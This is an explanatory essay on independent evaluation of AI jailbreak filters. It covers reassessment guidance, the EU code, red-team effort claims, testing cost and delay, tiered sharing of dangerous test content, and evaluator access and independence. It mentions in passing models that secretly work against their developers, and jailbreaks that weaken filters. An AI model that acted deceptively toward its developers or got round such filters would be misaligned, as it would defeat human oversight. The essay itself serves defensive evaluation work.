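A safety claim should also state what would make it expire. AISI recommends regular reassessment because new jailbreaks can weaken a filter that was strong at release. Under the EU code, companies should describe the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their justification. For the example filter, these could include a new type of attack or a change to the model behind the filter.

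None of these figures shows how long a determined attacker would need. Red teaming can estimate that effort, and AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a safety case, a structured argument that connects such evidence to a decision about release. Outsiders can also easily challenge a claim about effort. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's claims. The proposal concerns AI models that secretly work against their developers, but it suits filters well. If a company claims that no attack method will get its model to answer all of the test questions within 100 hours of skilled work, one attack that succeeds in 60 hours refutes the claim.

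### Objections and replies

Independent tests can be expensive. In 2023, Anthropic reported that one benchmark for social bias had taken about two person-years of work to develop, spread across eight people over six months. One of the company's best engineers then needed a week to implement it. A small company can't do this for every change to a filter, but it can tune on cheap generated tests and pay for a few hundred independent attacks at the end.

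Better statistics can reduce the cost of testing further. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions could replace several of the individual benchmarks they studied, which cut the cost by 97% to 99%. The ten questions predict a model's score on the full benchmark, but they can't reveal attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain.

Delay is a more serious objection for filters, because developers may need to respond to a new jailbreak within hours. The EU code suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. A developer shouldn't leave a known vulnerability open that long. It can release the repair immediately, say that no outside evaluator has tested the new version, and start the independent test at the same time. For a first release, the developer can book evaluators early and have them write their tests while it trains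 the filter.

Some companies may also fail to find a qualified evaluator. The EU code excuses them if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but they must then account for the extra uncertainty. It also exempts models similar to one already shown to be safe. The code is voluntary, and according to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Most companies that sell filters therefore face no such expectation.

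Sharing tests about weapons or cyberattacks could help the people the filter is meant to stop. AAIMES Network recommends giving different audiences different amounts of detail. The public would get a general description of the tests and perhaps some synthetic examples, trusted institutions would get more, and the developer would get the successful attacks so that it can fix the flaws they exploit. This limits who sees the dangerous content, but the public has to trust someone else's reading of the evidence.

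Anthropic found that some national security tests required testers with security clearances, who could not always share their results with the company. It also warned that testers could face legal trouble if a model produced controlled information, and asked governments to give such work legal protection.

Finally, outsiders may know too little about a system to test it well. In an early trial of outside testing, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, audited Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities. The audit took much more of Anthropic's engineering time than the company had expected. The auditors kept their methods largely secret to protect the test, and Anthropic later concluded that it could have helped them find more if it had known the details.

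Access has since improved. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving access similar to an employee's to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that METR would publish its findings. The EU code calls for evaluators to have adequate access, which can include a model's internal activity and a version with the fewest safeguards. Testers need that version to measure how much protection a filter adds.

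Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluators will achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings don't affect decisions. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), an article for the US broadcaster NPR, reports doubts about both the science of these evaluations and the field's independence. Close access could make evaluators less independent, since those who work alongside a company's staff may come to think about threats as the staff do.

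For filters, the problem can be partly solved by having information flow mainly from the developer to the evaluators. The evaluators can learn everything about the filter, including its training data and its list of risks, and use it to look for what the developer left out. The developer should learn nothing about the final tests until it has frozen the filter. It can then receive the successful attacks and repair the faults, while the evaluators prepare different tests for the next version. Under the EU code, a company can normally delay publication of outside findings by no more than 30 business days, which gives it time to make those repairs first.
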